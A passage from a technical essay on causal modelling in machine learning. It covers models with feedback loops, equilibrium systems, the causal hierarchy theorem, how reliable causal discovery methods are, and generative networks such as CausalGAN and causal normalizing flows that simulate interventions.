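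If we add 1.5 to the equation for Y at every step of the two-variable loop, Y settles at 4 and X at 3, the same values as when we hold Y at 4. We get this result either by running the steps until the values settle or by adding 1.5 to the equation for Y in the original pair and solving the two equations together. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) shows that the two procedures agree for a general class of linear time-series models.

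### No solution, or too many

The equations for the loop with X and Y have exactly one solution before and after the intervention. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) covers the general case. The equations X := Y + U² and Y := X have no solution unless U is 0. The equations X := Y − Y² + U² and Y := X have two solutions, with both variables equal to U or both equal to −U.

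An intervention can also destroy a solution that existed before. Take three variables with

A := B + U_A,  B := A + C + U_B,  C := −A + U_C

These equations have one solution for every draw of the noise terms. But if we set C to 1, the other two equations have a solution only when U_A + U_B = −1, which practically never happens. If we also set B to 1, the equations are solvable again.

Having more than one solution is worse for the asymmetry. Suppose A := 0 and B := B. Any value of B satisfies the second equation, and there is no arrow from A to B. B could still be −1 whenever we set A to −1 and 1 whenever we set A to 1, without breaking any equation. The equations therefore allow an intervention to affect a variable that isn't a descendant of its target.

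This example suggests how to extend the proof to models with loops. The equations for the non-descendants contain only non-descendants and their noise terms, and an intervention on the target doesn't change these equations. If they have exactly one solution for each draw of the noise, the intervention can't change that solution either, so the proof doesn't need a causal order. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* defines a class of "simple" models that guarantee this condition, because any group of equations in them has exactly one solution given the values of everything outside the group. Simple models can have loops and still keep many of the convenient properties of models without them.

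Counterfactuals about particular cases have the same difficulty with solutions. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, 2025) develops a theory of these counterfactuals for models with loops, using soft interventions that shift or rescale a variable's mechanism.

### Models of systems at rest

Scientists often know a system only in equilibrium, after its feedback has settled. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) shows how to derive a causal model of such a system from the equations for how it changes over time. At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, which gives one equation per variable. To intervene on a variable, we replace the equation that came from its own rate of change. This works if the system is stable, meaning that it settles at a single resting point both before and after the intervention.

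It matters which equation belongs to which variable. For example, suppose water runs into a bathtub at 6 litres a minute, the outflow in litres a minute is twice the pressure at the drain, and the pressure equals the depth in suitable units. The water level is steady when the outflow is also 6 litres a minute, which requires a pressure of 3 and a depth of 3.

In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon introduced a method for reading a causal order off a set of equations by finding which can be solved first. For the tub at rest, the inflow determines the outflow, the outflow determines the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. Keeping the tub filled to a depth of 5 sets the pressure to 5 and the outflow to 10 litres a minute, even though depth comes last in this order and looks like a pure effect. By the rule about descendants, fixing the depth should leave the pressure and the outflow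 unchanged.

*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) discusses this problem, which Dash had described in 2005, and explains why it doesn't contradict a proof that equilibrium models predict interventions correctly. The requirement that outflow equal inflow came from the rate of change of the depth, so it belongs to the depth, and an intervention on the depth should delete it. Simon's method reassigns it to the outflow, so the intervention deletes the link between pressure and depth instead, and the prediction is wrong. The prediction is correct if every equation stays with its original variable.

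Even this procedure fails for some systems. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) studies a basic enzyme reaction, in which an enzyme binds to a substrate to form a complex that then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate. The reaction never uses up the enzyme, so the total of free and bound enzyme stays at its starting amount, and the level at which the substrate settles depends on that amount. Setting the rates of change to zero gives the same equations for every starting amount, so the equations have many solutions and don't determine which one the reaction will reach. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of the four concentrations can describe the reaction completely.

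Unless we hold the complex at exactly the level where it turns into product as fast as substrate flows in, the difference between substrate and free enzyme keeps changing forever, so there is no equilibrium to predict. Blom and colleagues propose a more general kind of model, in which each equation is listed with the interventions under which it holds, but it has no intuitive graph so far. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) offers a less general approach that is easier to reason with.

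Data from a system at equilibrium may not be enough to choose among such models. According to *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026), the effect of an intervention depends on how the system reaches equilibrium, and different processes can lead to the same distribution. So anyone who applies the rule about descendants to a system with feedback needs to know something about how that system behaves over time.

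### Where the asymmetry comes from

Laws often run equally well in both directions, so they don't by themselves explain the asymmetry, even though unrolling a loop in time makes it look as if they do. In the two-variable loop, Y at time 1 is 0.5 times X at time 0, plus 1, and we can also use this law to compute the earlier value from the later one. If Y is 4 at time 1, then X was 6 at time 0, not 2. Backtracking counterfactuals work this way: they keep all the laws and change the present, which changes the past too. The do-operator keeps the past the same by breaking one law at one moment.

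Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced physics has no use for causes and that exact science should drop the notion. The fundamental laws of physics relate the states of a whole system at different times, and he saw nothing in them that marks one state as producing another. Cartwright answered in 1979 that practical reasoning needs causal knowledge. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the direction of causation comes from.

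Pearl accepts much of Russell's point. In a model of the entire universe, causation disappears because nothing is left outside to intervene. Scientists instead study a piece of the world and treat the rest as background. In Pearl's view, this choice of what to include creates the asymmetry, because it lets us talk about changing the piece from outside. When someone pushes a barometer's needle, the hand is outside the model of air, needle and weather. If the model also included the person's muscles and reasons for pushing, the push would be another event with causes inside the model.

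Leaving whatever intervenes out of a causal model allows for interventions, but it doesn't determine which variables cause which. Two people could both leave out the hand that pushes a barometer's needle and still disagree about whether the push deletes the equation for the needle or the equation for the air pressure. They could find out by pushing the needle and watching the weather, so something in the world must make one of them right.

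In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain this difference between causes and effects by a difference between past and future. He argued that an event typically leaves many later traces, each enough to show that it happened, while few things before it would be enough to guarantee it. To imagine a different present, we can therefore keep the past as it was and suppose one small violation of the laws of nature just before the change. Keeping the future the same would take many more violations, because we would have to remove every trace. Lewis thought this was true of worlds like ours but not logically necessary. His argument explains why earlier causes stay fixed, but the equations of a causal model don't specify the order of events in time, so it helps only where we already know which variable comes first.

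Woodward starts with a flagpole and its shadow. We can calculate the pole's height, the sun's angle or the shadow's length from the other two. Yet the height and the angle explain the shadow's length, while the shadow's length doesn't explain the height. Interventions correctly capture this difference, since shortening the pole changes the shadow, but altering the shadow with a barrier doesn't change the pole. Woodward admits that this won't satisfy anyone puzzled about causal direction itself, because an intervention is already a cause of the thing it changes.

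He therefore looks for ordinary facts that support the judgement, and finds them in independence and invariance. The sun's angle changes over the day independently of the pole's height. A 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 17-metre shadow when it is at 30 degrees, but the way height and angle determine the shadow's length stays the same. If the shadow and the angle caused the height, they would have to vary in step all day to keep the height at exactly 10 metres. Statistical methods for finding causal direction look for similar patterns.

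Woodward's proposal seems the most useful of these, since it gives us something to look for in a particular system, though he doesn't offer it as a definition of causal direction. He thinks many systems in our world have the necessary independence, but that nothing guarantees it. We can imagine a world where a hidden common cause always determines both what experimenters decide to do and what happens afterwards. Their manipulations would then seem to have effects when they had none, and nobody could learn about causes by experiment.

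## Where a learned model gets its causal direction

Machine-learning researchers usually start from samples, not from known equations. Suppose we have unlimited samples of X and Y from the running example, where X := U_X and Y := X + U_Y, and we want a model that reproduces them. The original equations would do. So would this pair, which runs the other way:

Y := W_Y,  X := Y/2 + W_X

Here W_Y and W_X are independent normal noise terms with mean 0 and variances 2 and 0.5. Y has variance 2, X has variance 2/4 + 0.5 = 1, and their covariance is 2/2 = 1, all as in the original model. These three numbers determine the joint distribution of two jointly normal variables with mean 0, so both models produce data with the same distribution.

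The original and reversed models predict different effects of interventions. After do(Y = 3), X keeps its mean of 0 in the original model, but in the reversed model X becomes 1.5 + W_X, so its mean is 1.5. In both models, an intervention changes only the descendants of the variable it sets, but the descendant is Y in the original model and X in the reversed one.

Collecting more data or using a larger network doesn't help. Training typically rewards a generative model for giving the observed data a high probability, and these two models give any data set the same probability.

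### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is the norm. Pearl's ladder has three levels of questions, about seeing, doing and imagining, and their causal hierarchy theorem shows that the answers on one level almost never determine the answers on a higher one. Observations don't determine the effects of interventions, and even a complete set of experiments doesn't determine what would have happened in particular past cases.

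The theorem covers models without loops whose variables take finitely many values. Let M* be the true model. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to M*, if every structural causal model that agrees with M* on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the whole higher layer. Models that agree on all three layers count as one point in a finite-dimensional space. The theorem is that the points where any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero, meaning that together they take up no volume. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of collapse.

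In a few models, experiments determine the answer to every counterfactual. For example, if X is a fair coin toss and Y := X, any other equation for Y would give a different experimental result. But observations alone never determine all the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observations but different effects.

This holds even when the variables look unrelated. Suppose that in one model, treatment and recovery are independent fair coin tosses, so treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues build another model from two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. People take the treatment if the coins match. They recover if U₁ is 1, or if they take the treatment while U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1. The second case never arises without intervention, because the coins don't match, so the observations still look like two independent tosses. But if everyone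 has to take the treatment, it arises a quarter of the time and the recovery rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Cartwright had summarized the general idea in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes from observations. It means that doing so requires added assumptions, and much of their work is about which ones are enough.

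### What a neural network adds

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a large enough network need not find the true mechanisms. The paper defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which every function is an ordinary feedforward network and every noise term is uniform between 0 and 1. For any structural causal model their theorem covers, some neural causal model matches it on all three layers. The hierarchy theorem still holds, however, so for almost every true model, some other neural causal model fits the observations perfectly but predicts different effects of interventions. Training on observations therefore provides no reason to arrive at the model that matches on all three layers.

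A causal graph narrows the choice of model by giving each variable its own network, whose inputs are the variable's parents in the graph and some noise. If the graph marks a hidden common cause of several variables, their networks share a noise input. After training the networks to match the data, we intervene by replacing one network's output with a constant, just as we would replace an equation. When the graph is right, the fit is perfect and no networks share noise, this gives the correct distribution for every intervention, even if the networks don't resemble the true equations.

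A model of X and Y can fit the data equally well with the arrow pointing either way, so the trained model's causal direction comes from the graph that someone supplied.

When networks do share noise, the graph doesn't always determine the effect of an intervention. Xia and colleagues test whether it does by training two copies of the model to fit the data, one while making the effect as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. If the two copies agree on the effect, the graph and the data determine it. The test is always right with perfect training and unlimited data, but in practice someone has to decide how small a gap counts as agreement. Simulations with eight graphs, four of which determine the effect, supported the method.

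### Expert knowledge and time order

The simplest way to get a causal graph is to ask someone who knows the subject. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) uses the example of altitude and temperature, where it is obvious that higher altitude causes lower temperature and not the reverse.

Time order also helps, since causes rarely if ever come after their effects. Combined with other principles, such as the causal Markov condition, it is sometimes enough to determine the whole graph. But Woodward points out that information about time order is often unavailable. Economists measure output over a whole quarter, brain scanners may be too slow to show which region became active first, and a personality trait has no particular date. Even when we know the order, it rules out only one direction. A barometer falls before a storm arrives but doesn't cause it.

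### Clues in the noise

The reversed model for X and Y fits only because all the noise is normal. If U_X and U_Y are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the best straight line for predicting Y from X has a slope of 1. Its residual is U_Y, which ranges from −1 to 1 whatever X is.

The best line for predicting X from Y still has a slope of 1/2, with a residual of X − Y/2. When Y is 0, this residual can be anything from −1 to 1. When Y is 1, X must lie between 0 and 1, so the residual lies between −0.5 and 0.5. When Y is 2, X must be 1 and the residual is 0. The reversed model would therefore need noise that shrinks as Y moves away from 0, which violates the assumption that its noise is independent of Y, so only the original direction fits.

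This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) explains that the residual in the wrong direction contains the same noise terms as the predictor. In this example, the residual is (U_X − U_Y)/2 and the predictor Y is U_X + U_Y. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem says that two such sums of independent noise terms can be independent only if every noise term they share is normal. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that checking for correlation isn't enough, because least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the predictor in either direction.

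For more variables, *A direct method for estimating a causal ordering* (2014) describes a method that removes one variable's influence at a time and recovers the causal order in as many steps as there are variables. The method is guaranteed to succeed if the data follow the model exactly. Additive-noise methods extend the approach to curved relationships of the form Y := f(X) + U_Y. They fit a curve in each direction and select the direction in which the residual is independent of the predictor.

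*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists several other assumptions that make the direction recoverable, and warns that all are hard to verify. One is that the noise terms have equal variances. This would identify the direction in the running example even with normal noise, since both variances are 1 in the original model but 2 and 0.5 in the reversed one. However, measuring Y in different units would change the variance of its noise, so it is hard to see why this assumption would hold in practice.

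Data from more than one population provide another clue, related to the invariance that Woodward looks for. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf's *Generalization in anti-causal learning* assumes that the mechanism leading from cause to effect stays the same when the distribution of the cause changes. The reverse relationship generally changes. If X had a variance of 4 in a second population, the slope for predicting Y from X would still be 1, but the slope for predicting X from Y would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who compared the two populations could infer that X is the cause, provided nothing else differed.

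### How reliable these methods are

Researchers commonly test such methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Each pair contains data on two variables, and experts have judged which one is the cause. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), this collection of 108 pairs is the only widely accepted real-world data set for the problem.

Guessing which of two variables causes the other would be right half the time. Mooij and Peters (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, reported that one of the best methods, based on additive noise, was right 63 percent of the time on 100 pairs of variables, plus or minus 10 points. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reported accuracies of 54.1 and 66.3 percent for two versions of its test on 98 pairs.

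Some published figures are higher. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, reports accuracies from 54.5 to 77.2 percent for several methods rerun on about 100 pairs, without tuning and with an answer required for every pair. The best method, SLOPE, had a published accuracy of 82.4 percent. Stienstra came close to that figure by leaving out the pairs for which SLOPE had given no answer.

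Stienstra also tried a crude method that sorts one variable by the other and measures how well an ordinary file compressor shrinks the result. It scored 74.7 percent. But it scored 27.6 percent on artificial relationships that were noise-free and perfectly reversible, where there was no direction to find and accuracy should have been about 50 percent. At least some of its answers therefore reflect the shape of the data rather than causation, so a good score on the Tübingen pairs is weaker evidence than it seems.

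Recovering a whole graph is harder. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 artificial models with known graphs. Some models are randomly generated, some imitate practical processes such as healthcare and transport, and some are built around scientific formulas. The table shows F1 scores for five of the methods when they were given only observations. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect graph scores 1.

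| Method | Random models | Practical processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a random order (control) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GIES, a search over graphs | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| TabCausal, a pretrained network | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause, a pretrained network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

LiNGAM does no better overall than the control, probably because many of these models break its assumption of linearity. The best scores come from FoundCause, a network that Blöbaum and colleagues trained on artificial causal models to turn a data set directly into a graph. Li and colleagues caution that pretrained networks may score well partly because the models they trained on resemble those in the test. FoundCause led only narrowly on 14 real and semi-artificial data sets, with an F1 of 0.531 against 0.516 for the runner-up. Its developers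 acknowledge that it still relies on assumptions about which causal models are likely, which come from its training examples.

### Learning from interventions on images

We could distinguish the two models for X and Y with an experiment that sets Y to various values and checks whether X changes. In practice, the gain from experiments depends on which variables they cover and how a method uses the results. When Li and colleagues replaced 200 of every 1,000 observations with interventional data, GIES improved from 0.47 to 0.52 on the scientific formulas but stayed at 0.48 on the random models.

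Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, built a system that chooses its own interventions and learns from images of the results. It works in simulated scenes with objects such as dominoes, gears, a spring and a seesaw. The researchers specify the variables in each scene and provide labelled training images, but not the causal graph.

An encoder network first learns to read the variables' values from an image. Its readings may be slightly inaccurate, so the system sets each variable in turn to known values and fits a correction curve for it. Next, the system uses statistical tests on ordinary images to suggest which variables are directly connected and to determine the direction of some connections. It then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected connections. If B varies when the system changes A, but A doesn't vary when the system changes B, the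 connection runs from A to B. Finally, the system fits an equation for each variable from its direct causes and uses the equations to predict the results of new interventions.

In a controlled comparison on a domino scene, the system recovered the true graph with 1,800 extra images from interventions. With 1,800 extra images from ordinary observation instead, six connections still had no direction, and doubling the number to 3,600 made no difference. We would expect this from the hierarchy theorem. However, targeting the variable with the most undirected connections did not reduce the number of images needed compared with going through the variables in turn.

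The full system was less successful elsewhere. It found the exact graph in two of eight tasks, and its graphs in the other six were wrong by 4 to 9 arrows. It made fewer errors than two earlier systems on six tasks, but one of those systems made fewer on the other two.

Another comparison shows that a model can read images more accurately yet capture cause and effect less well. A version whose image-reading and image-drawing parts continued training together made smaller reading errors on average. But its errors in predicting the effects of interventions were twice as large, and three times as large for interventions stronger than those in training.

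Ding and colleagues assume that no variable outside the graph affects two variables inside it. The designer of a simulation can make sure of this, but someone working with photographs or medical records usually can't.

### Hidden common causes

A model can predict interventions wrongly even when all its arrows point the right way. Suppose the data for the running example include Y and Z but not X, and a network learns to generate Z from Y. The arrow from Y to Z is correct, but the network learns P(Z | Y), which also reflects the influence of X. When Y is 3, it therefore gives Z the observational mean of 4.5 instead of the mean of 3 that setting Y to 3 would produce.

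Methods that infer causal direction from data also have trouble when two variables share a hidden cause. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which one variable affects the other and 500 in which both only share a hidden cause. The compression method found the right direction for 88.6 percent of the first group. For the second group, where neither direction is right, its answers were no better than coin tosses. Its scores were much weaker for those pairs, which could serve as a warning, but SLOPE's scores could not be used this way.

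If we have measured suitable variables, we can correct for a common cause by back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here z stands for the values of the variables we adjust for. For each z, we find the distribution of the outcome Y among cases with X = x, then average these distributions, weighting each by how common z is in the whole population. Ordinary conditioning would weight them by how common z is among cases with X = x. The formula is valid if the adjustment variables are not descendants of X and block every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. In a model without hidden common causes, adjusting for all the non-descendants of X is always valid.

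The earlier example of the drug and the disease shows how much the weights matter. The back-door path runs from the drug to blood pressure, then to natural resistance, then to survival, and adjusting for blood pressure blocks it. Among people who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.6 percent of the others did. High blood pressure was present in 74 percent of those who took the drug and in only 24 percent of the whole population. Weighting by the first figure gives the misleading survival rate of 74 percent. Weighting by the second gives

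0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

which is the true survival rate if everyone takes the drug. Nobody had to measure resistance.

But sometimes there is no measured variable to adjust for. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which a hidden fair coin decides X and may also affect Y. If X is taking a treatment and Y is recovering, then in both models 1/4 of the people who take the treatment recover, as do 4/5 of those who don't. Both models also have the same graph, with an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of the two.

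The models differ only in what happens to people whose coin flip assigned them to no treatment but who have to take it anyway. In the first model, all of them recover, so the recovery rate under do(X = 1) is 5/8, the average of 1/4 for the half who would have taken the treatment regardless and 1 for the other half. In the second model, the other half also recover at a rate of 1/4, so the overall rate is 1/4. Nobody in the observed data acted against their coin flip, so no amount of data of this kind can show which model is right.

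The true rate could be as low as 1/8, if nobody in the second half recovers. Xia and colleagues' test, which uses two copies of the model, would find this range if the training worked well. Training a single model in the usual way would produce only one value from the range, with no sign that the others fit the data equally well.

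## Building a network in which interventions run only downstream

Someone who already has a causal graph can build it into a generative model. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) does this for images of faces, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with binary labels such as Male, Smiling and Mustache. The system first generates a set of labels, then a face to match.

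Each of the system's nine labels has its own small network, which takes noise and the label's parents as inputs, as in Xia and colleagues' models. The network for Mustache, for example, receives the value of Male. A separate generator takes all nine labels and more noise, and produces the image. Every label is a cause of the image, and the image has no effects. Kocaoglu and colleagues trained the label networks first because the system did not learn to draw faces when they tried to train labels and images together.

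Both parts are GANs, but the image generator is trained with two extra networks. The Labeler learns to predict labels from real photographs, and training rewards the generator when the Labeler can recover the intended labels from the generated images. On its own, this reward would encourage the generator to produce the same easily recognisable face whenever the eyeglasses label is 1. The Anti-Labeler learns to predict labels from generated images, which is easy if the generator keeps producing the same face for a label. Training therefore penalises the generator when the Anti-Labeler predicts correctly.

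### Women with mustaches

To apply do(Mustache = 1), we overwrite the output of the mustache network with 1 and run everything else as before. The network for Male doesn't receive the mustache label, so it produces men and women in the same proportions as without the intervention. About 42 percent of the people in CelebA are men, so about 58 percent of the faces should be women with mustaches.

To condition on Mustache = 1, Kocaoglu and colleagues generate many sets of labels and throw away those without a mustache. Nearly all the remaining sets are labeled male. The table compares the two operations for five labels, using shares calculated from the graph and the CelebA labels, not counts of generated faces.

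| Label set to 1 | Its cause | Share with the cause after intervening | Share with the cause after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | Male | 42% | about 100% |
| Bald | Male | 42% | about 100% |
| Wearing Lipstick | Male | 42% | about 0% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | Smiling | 48% | 76% |
| Narrow Eyes | Smiling | 48% | 59% |

The trained label networks came close to these figures. With the graph Kocaoglu and colleagues used for their images, 38 percent of the generated labels were male, and do(Mustache = 1) can't change that share.

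The evidence for the images is weaker. It consists of short rows of sample faces, in which men and women both have mustaches after the intervention and only men appear after conditioning. Nobody counted how often a generated face had the intended gender or mustache. Kocaoglu and colleagues note that ten images may be too few to show the difference for smiling.

An intervention on gender does affect mustaches. After do(Male = 0), the mustache network receives a 0 from its parent and outputs 0, since it has learned that women in CelebA have no mustaches. The share of faces with mustaches should fall from about 4 percent to practically none. Kocaoglu and colleagues derive this from the graph and show no images for it. They contrast it with earlier generators that drew each label independently, equivalent to a graph with no arrows between labels. In such a generator, do(Male = 0) would produce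 women with mustaches, because the mustache label would not depend on gender.

### What the guarantee requires

CausalGAN has much the same guarantee as Xia and colleagues' networks. Every intervention gives the right distribution if the graph is correct, no hidden variable affects two of the labels, and the fit is perfect. Kocaoglu and colleagues also require every combination of labels to have a positive probability.

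As with the two models for X and Y, a good fit doesn't show that the graph is correct. Kocaoglu and colleagues measured fit by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance between their main graph's distribution and the data's was about 0.14, partly because the graph treats age and gender as independent. Older men made up 9 percent of its output but 15 percent of the data. They then ordered the nine labels and drew an arrow from each label to every later one. The distance fell to nearly 0, both with these arrows and with every arrow reversed. In the reversed graph, Male is an effect of Mustache, so do(Mustache = 1) would change the gender labels.

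The mustache example, the paper's best known, also violates the condition on combinations of labels, as Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because CelebA has no women with mustaches. The gender labels are still correct, since their distribution is in the data. But the image generator has to draw from P(image | Male = 0, Mustache = 1), and the photographs contain no information about that distribution. After do(Mustache = 1), 58 percent of the faces should be women, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the images.

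To draw those faces, the generator must combine what it has learned about mustaches on men with what it has learned about women's faces. The results look sensible, but another generator could fit CelebA equally well and draw something very different for the same labels. Kocaoglu and colleagues report that the extrapolation works when they don't train the model for very long. This suggests that it depends on properties of a partly trained network, since the data and the causal graph don't change during training.

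In training, Kocaoglu and colleagues also depart from their proof by phasing out the Anti-Labeler, which the proof requires. Late in training, the generated faces look real, so the Labeler and the Anti-Labeler label them in much the same way, and the generator can't make the Labeler accurate while making the Anti-Labeler inaccurate.

### Interventions in a normalizing flow

Intervening in CausalGAN is simple because each label has a network of its own. It is harder when a single network produces all the variables at once. In the running example, such a network could compute

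X = U_X,  Y = U_X + U_Y,  Z = 2U_X + U_Y + U_Z

This gives the same values as the original equations, but Z no longer depends on Y explicitly. If we overwrite Y with 3, Z doesn't change, which is wrong.

Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, solve this problem by changing the noise and leaving the network alone. Run backwards, a flow for the running example computes

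U_X = X,  U_Y = Y − X,  U_Z = Z − X − Y

Their procedure for do(Y = 3) has four steps, shown here with the earlier noise draw.

1. Run the flow forwards on the noise (1, −0.5, 0.25), which gives X = 1, Y = 0.5 and Z = 1.75.
2. Replace the value of Y by 3.
3. Run the flow backwards on the altered values and keep only the noise term for Y, which is 3 − 1 = 2.
4. Run the flow forwards again with this new U_Y and the original U_X and U_Z. The result is X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 4.25.

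These are the values we got earlier by replacing the equation for Y. Step 3 keeps only one noise term because the backward run also gives a new value for U_Z (1.75 − 1 − 3 = −2.25), and using it would bring Z back to 1.75.

The procedure does not change the ancestors of Y because U_Y doesn't enter their equations. Javaloy and colleagues also prove that it removes their influence on Y, as cutting the arrows into Y would. In the example, the new noise term is U_Y = 3 − X. If X rises by one unit, U_Y falls by one and Y stays at 3. X can still affect Z directly, but no longer through Y. The noise terms are no longer independent after the intervention, since U_Y now depends on U_X.

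CAREFL, an earlier flow, ignores Y's parents when it sets U_Y. Its implemented procedure finds the noise term for a case in which Y is 3 and every other variable is 0, which gives U_Y = 3 here. When X is 1, Y then becomes 4 instead of the intended 3. The procedure works only for variables without parents.

Changing the noise can give a variable only the values that some noise value can produce, whereas replacing the equation has no such limit. If U_Y could only lie between −1 and 1, no noise value would give Y = 3 when X is 1, but we could still write Y := 3 in the original equations. Similarly, no noise in a model perfectly trained on CelebA would produce a woman with a mustache.

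### Why cutting connections can fail

Another approach is to cut connections inside the network. VACA, a variational autoencoder whose layers follow the causal graph, cuts every connection through which the ancestors could influence the target. Javaloy and colleagues give an example in which this leads to a wrong answer. Suppose the true model is

A := U_A,  B := A² · U_B,  C := 2A + B/A + B/A² + U_C

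A network with one hidden layer can reproduce it. The hidden layer has three units, one in the place of each variable:

H_A = U_A,  H_B = U_A · U_B,  H_C = U_A + U_B + U_C

The output layer then computes

A = H_A,  B = H_A · H_B,  C = H_A + H_B + H_C

Suppose A = 2 and U_C = 0, and we set B to 4. The true equations give C = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. VACA's procedure puts 4 in B's place in every layer, including the hidden one, which gives C = 12. The error comes from the hidden unit H_B, which holds an intermediate step in computing B and should have been 2. The flow's procedure sets U_B to 1 and the network computes the rest, which gives C = 7.

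Javaloy and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated models with curved relationships. They ran CAREFL with their own procedure for interventions. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the predicted average effects of interventions.

| Simulated model | Causal flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, all connected | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| Nine variables in two chains | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
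| Four variables with a confounder | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The causal flow was given the true graph and CAREFL only the causal order, which may explain the small gap between them. VACA was also given the graph, but it fitted the original data badly too, so its handling of interventions isn't the only source of its errors.

The method assumes that the graph has no loops, that the noise terms are independent, and that each equation is invertible, so that a variable and its parents determine its noise term. All the simulated models satisfy these assumptions. Under them, a flow that has the right causal order and perfectly matches the data recovers each noise term up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear. When researchers don't know how some variables affect one another, Javaloy and colleagues put those variables into a block. The flow then supports interventions on the whole block, but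 not on individual variables within it.

### Deeper flows

Javaloy and colleagues recommend a flow with a single layer, because extra layers can introduce influences that the graph forbids. Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024), in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, explain this with the example of university admissions. Gender and age affect an applicant's score, and only the score directly affects the decision. Suppose a first layer combines the score with gender and age, as the graph allows, and a second layer uses the result to compute the noise term for the decision. Gender can then affect the decision through the hidden unit for the score, even among applicants with the same score.

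Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with a faulty model. In the true system, gender raises the score by one unit. In the faulty model, gender lowers the score by one unit and adds two units directly to the decision, so its overall effect on admissions is the same. The difference between men's and women's scores has the opposite sign in the two systems, so their data can be told apart, although the paper describes them as indistinguishable. Given the right causal order, a perfect fit would rule out such a direct link, but in practice training may stop at an imperfect fit that includes one.

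One remedy is to sort the variables into batches, so that each variable comes after its parents, and to transform one batch at a time. In the admissions system, gender and age come first, then the score, then the decision. Any number of layers can compute the decision, but they receive only the finished score and the decision's own noise, so gender can affect the decision only through the score.

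Researchers disagree about whether the extra layers are necessary. Javaloy and colleagues argue that one layer can approximate any model of the kind they consider. Zhou and colleagues reply that nobody has proved this for an actual network design, and they show a single-layer flow whose noise terms clearly don't follow the normal distribution they were supposed to match. On German credit records, they report that their deeper flow reduced a measure of individual unfairness from 9 percent to zero and raised accuracy from 73 to 75.8 percent.

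### Hidden common causes of images

CausalGAN and the flows all assume no hidden confounders. Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu drop this assumption in *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*. Their algorithm, ID-GEN, needs a graph that shows which variables share a hidden cause, but doesn't need to model the hidden causes themselves.

In the simplest cases, the algorithm carries out back-door adjustment by sampling. For example, suppose we want to sample a brain scan after setting the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, to v. We draw an age and a total brain volume from the whole population, then give both, along with v, to a network that generates scans. This network can be an ordinary diffusion model trained to generate scans from those three inputs.

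A harder example involves chest X-rays. A doctor makes a diagnosis from an X-ray and writes a report based only on the diagnosis. The hospital affects both the look of its X-rays and the style of its reports, but the data don't record the hospital. A network that learns to write reports directly from X-rays will pick up the link between the two, and may do badly at a new hospital. The report that would follow from setting the X-ray to x has the distribution

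P(r | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) · P(r | x′, s)

where s is the diagnosis, r is the report and x′ is another X-ray. Calculating these sums over all possible X-rays is hopeless, but sampling from them is easy. One network produces a diagnosis from x. We then pick an unrelated X-ray x′ at random, and another network writes a report from x′ and the diagnosis. The random X-ray stands in for a random hospital, so the style of the report no longer depends on x. This is what the asymmetry requires, because changing an X-ray doesn't change which hospital took it.

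Rahman and colleagues prove that their algorithm can sample from the result of an intervention whenever the graph and the observed distribution determine that result. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure, as it would in the earlier example where treatment and recovery both depend on the same hidden coin toss. In Xia and colleagues' method, networks that share noise must be trained together, which Rahman and colleagues argue is difficult when several variables are images.

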